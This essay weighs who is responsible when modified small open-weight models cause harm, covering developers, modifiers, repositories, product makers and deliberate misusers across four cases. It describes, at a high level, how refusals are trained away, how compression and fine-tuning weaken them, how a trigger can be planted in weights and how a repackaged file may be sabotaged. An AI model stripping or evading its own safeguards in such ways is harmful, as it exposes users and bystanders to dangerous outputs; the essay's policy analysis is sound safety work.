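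The case for giving developers a special duty at release is that they can't undo the release and they know that people will modify the model. More than 230 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta and Hugging Face, have signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open weights against restrictions. The signatories still acknowledge that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they don't say who should answer when one of those versions hurts someone.

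In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung expect that governments will need to make developers reduce the risks of later modification. Some developers already accept a version of this responsibility. The AI company Thinking Machines explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that it didn't count refusals as a durable safeguard for its Inkling models, because anyone can train them away. Before release, it therefore trained and tested versions that comply with harmful requests. These versions were no more useful for weapons or cyberattacks than open models people could already download.

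Other developers publish less. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in 2025 to run similar tests. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable results.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the duties they propose, such as capping the amount of retraining, would be impractical for open models. A developer also can't predict every modification. But developers of open models can still test them, provide warnings and clear documentation, and leave what Williams and colleagues call a buffer, a safety margin wide enough to allow for likely changes. For a small model, predictable changes include storing it at 4 bits and training it on everyday instructions.

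The duty's supporters may not want it to cover small models at all. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He was also encouraged by industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely. Özcan and colleagues also warn against judging all open-weight models alike, since some of the ten most-downloaded text generators were about 400 times larger than others.

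Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies that sell closed models stand to benefit from scrutiny of open ones. Critics suspect these companies of seeking rules that would entrench their position. Amodei denies ever wanting a ban. The suspicion has less force for small models, given the exemption.

### Product makers and the context of use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that few safety questions can be answered by looking at the model alone, because so much depends on where and how people use it. For example, the same model can write code that records keystrokes for accessibility software or for a malicious email attachment.

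The argument that product makers should bear most of the responsibility needs a further premise, that whoever can prevent harm most easily should do so. That is usually the product maker, who chooses the setting, has the finished model file before customers do, and can compare its refusals with the original model's in about three hours on a spare laptop. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws on European law and similarly places product liability on those who deploy modified models.

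*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (O'Keefe, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to ruling out either model-level or product-level precautions in advance. Some precautions make sense in the model and others in the product. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data clearly belongs at the model level, since the six-person company can't do it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* sets out both sides but finds many of the criticisms of model-level rules compelling. Critics say these rules can hold back useful products while preventing little harm.

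Product makers may also know too little about the model to find and fix its faults. Williams and colleagues raise this concern about everyone who modifies models, and add that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, some of which would leave the market or ignore the rules. The worry about lack of knowledge seems overstated for refusals, because a company can count them without knowing how the developer trained the model, and can ship a different file if it can't repair a bad one. The worry is better founded for faults that ordinary test prompts would miss, such as a trigger that somebody planted in the weights.

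### People who misuse a model on purpose

Almost nobody disputes that criminals should answer for their crimes. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, want enforcers to hold bad actors accountable "rather than blaming the tools". They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The reasoning is that the criminal chose to do harm, while most people use a general-purpose tool lawfully and would also be burdened by any restriction on it.

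Holding the criminal responsible only works if someone can identify them, which is harder without a provider's logs, but the police often have other evidence. For example, a keystroke recorder has to send the stolen passwords somewhere, and the thief has to log in with them or sell them.

It is doubtful that blaming the person who misuses a model should excuse its maker. Punishing a drunk driver, for example, doesn't settle whether the bar was careless. Blaming the misuser also doesn't address harm that no one intended. The non-profit Partnership on AI distinguishes deliberate misuse from reckless use, which results from misguided or uninformed actions. The hobbyist who removed the printer's protection and the company that never tested its file were at worst reckless.

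### How much risk a small model adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a small model adds almost none, new duties on its developer would impose some burden but prevent very little harm. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied this reasoning to open models in 2024 and, according to Ramaswamy and Perault, concluded that the government should monitor them without restricting them.

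The argument seems especially strong for small models, because anyone who finds one too weak can download a stronger one for free. It also has some technical support. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite evidence that removing safeguards unlocks less dangerous capability in smaller models. Williams and colleagues also found verified examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", though they suspect this is partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

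How much risk a release appears to add depends on what it is compared with. NTIA compared open models with proprietary ones, while Thinking Machines compared its models with open ones already available. With the second baseline, every release can look harmless because the one before it was nearly as dangerous. If each release raised the risk by 5 percent, nobody would object to any of them, but the risk would almost double after 14 releases (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98). For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

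Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that risk depends on how easily people can get and use a model, as well as on its capabilities. Thinking Machines treats a finding of no new dangerous capability as "important but not sufficient" and also considers accessibility. Small models mostly add access rather than capability. Another model among the thousands on Hugging Face adds little access, but one built into every new phone could add a lot.

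The marginal risk argument, which compares a model with other available tools, fits accidents badly. A thief who gets a refusal from one model will try another, but the hobbyist with the 3D printer asked only once, and a warning about fire might have been enough. The fact that a dozen other models would have written the same code doesn't lessen the harm to the hobbyist. Marginal risk is a good argument against making the developers of small models guard against determined criminals, but a much weaker one against asking them to prevent accidents, and it doesn't excuse the company at all.

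### Two published divisions of labour

In April 2024, Partnership on AI held a workshop with GitHub on who should do what. The resulting guidance, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024), lists 15 measures and names one or more main actors for each. Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026 for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

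| Party | Partnership on AI | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Main actor for 12 measures, including filtering data, safety tests and guidance for others | Filter data, test the worst modified versions, choose how to release, document the model |
| Modifier | Main actor for 1: safeguards suited to its particular use | Set up its own internal governance |
| Repository or hosting provider | Main actor for 5, including moderating the models it hosts | The same, plus controls on access |
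| Product maker | Main actor for 6, including safeguards, monitoring and a way to report incidents | The same as a modifier, plus checks on customers and monitoring of use |

Partnership on AI and Tse and colleagues both ask little of modifiers. Partnership on AI gives them only a secondary role in safety testing, although they are often the last people to change the weights. It expected them to need closer attention as their part of the industry matured. Tse and colleagues explain that modifiers, hosts and deployers (roughly, product makers) each need their own governance because the developer's controls "do not travel with the weights", but they give few specific duties. They leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies a released model for harmful purposes.

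Their framework covers only a "narrow subset" of models, those close to the frontier in dangerous areas. For models well below the frontier, they suggest simplified testing and self-governance by industry and the open-source community. A 3-billion-parameter model would almost certainly fall in their green zone, where the developer may release the weights in full. They still expect the developer to follow basic safety practices, document the model and pay attention to feedback, and the risk from versions stripped of their safeguards must also be acceptable.

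Only some of the reasoning about large open models applies to small ones. Tse and colleagues think misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups because these models are expensive to run and retrain. Small models don't have this barrier, so the people who misuse them are more likely to be ordinary people with little money or skill. Customer checks and monitoring by product makers won't work on an offline laptop.

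The accident risks they describe, however, apply to models of any size. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and a flaw in one popular model spreads to everything people build on it. They also tell developers to retest after any material change to the training data or post-training. If the same rule applied to people who modify models and expressly included compression, it would cover the six-person company's file.

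### Four cases

The table applies four of the arguments to four cases. It leaves out marginal risk, which only concerns who should escape new duties.

| Argument | Untested compression removed refusals | Harmless fine-tuning weakened them | A user stripped the safeguards | A company shipped an anonymous file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Company | Company | User | Company and repackager; repository for what it showed about the file |
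| Duty at release | Developer too, if it never tested common formats | Developer too, if it gave no warning | Developer too, if it never tested a stripped version | Developer only for faults in the original |
| Product makers bear most | Company | Company | User, if the product's own safeguards were reasonable | Company |
| Deliberate misuse | No answer | No answer | User | Repackager, if it was sabotage |

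**The compressed file.** None of the arguments excuses the company, which chose the format and sold the result without running a test that would have taken an afternoon. The developer's share of responsibility is more debatable, and cost helps to settle it. Suppose 500 companies ship the same unmodified model in the same 4-bit format, and a refusal test costs $1,000. If each company runs its own test, they spend $500,000 in total, mostly to learn the same thing. The developer could publish an official 4-bit file and test it once for $1,000. A duty to test the few formats that nearly everyone uses therefore seems reasonable, even for small models. The six-person company would still need its own test, because it retrained the model first and because the program and settings can also affect the result.

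**Harmless fine-tuning.** The case against the developer is weaker here. There are only a few popular compression formats but far too many datasets to test, so a developer can try one or two typical datasets and warn people about the rest. The company has a better excuse than before, since nothing in its code examples looked dangerous, and Williams and colleagues accept that modifiers may weaken safeguards without knowing it. But researchers published this effect in 2023, so the company can't treat it as new in 2027.

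A student who uploads a fine-tuned model for fun deserves more leniency. It would be fair to ask the student to describe the training and say that nobody tested the result. Companies reuse such uploads. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of public fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, describes organisations that must decide whether to deploy, block or patch a model without full details of how the supplier trained it. If the student's page clearly warns users and a company ships the model anyway, the company should answer for any harm.

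**The user who strips the safeguards.** When a customer retrains the model to stop refusing and then has it write the keystroke recorder, all sides blame the customer. The people who made this easy are harder to judge. Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, so ordinary users don't need the skill to do it themselves. Such a team controls that step, but it may be studying refusals and want no one to get hurt.

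Under the bar analogy, the question is whether the danger was visible. A model page that advertises malware would meet that test, but the word "uncensored" alone probably would not. Partnership on AI wants hosting services to make it harder to find models that people have set up to do harm. Buytaert's list for repositories covers only origin and file integrity, so the two disagree about whether Hugging Face should act on a page that advertises malware.

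The original developer could foresee all this. If it tested a version with the safeguards removed, as Thinking Machines did, and found nothing beyond what existing tools offer, it has done about as much as anyone can ask of it on the grounds that it released the model.

**The anonymous repackager.** Suppose the company saves time by shipping a 4-bit model file uploaded by a pseudonymous account that has since disappeared. The model refuses almost no requests, because of either bad settings or sabotage. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists conditions under which nobody can be held to account for an AI failure, including two that apply here: the supply chain crosses several organisations, and no one can trace the cause. The model card won't help much, since Chae and colleagues note that cards can't allocate responsibility and seldom disclose which other models shaped the one they describe.

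But the company can be responsible for shipping the file even if it doesn't know who made it. It could have downloaded the developer's original and compressed it with a single command. European product liability law also holds a seller responsible for defects in a free component.

### When there is no company

Someone is responsible in all four cases, and in three of them it is the company. The writers agree on this and on the responsibility of a user who intends harm. They disagree about the developer's duty to test modified versions of a small model and about how far a repository should police what it stores. These disputes are mostly about precautions, and few writers claim that a developer that tested carefully and warned people should still be held responsible for what a stranger did later.

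This leaves a gap when no company stands between the stranger and the victim. Suppose the hobbyist downloads the anonymous file, runs it in llama.cpp and asks the same question about the printer. The repackager has vanished, the developer's original model would have refused to answer, and the repository only stored the file. A neighbour who was burned could sue the hobbyist, who would have nobody to sue in turn. The victim of a keystroke recorder is in much the same position if the police never find the thief. Stricter testing before release might make both events rarer, but a developer whose model passed every test would still not have to compensate these victims.
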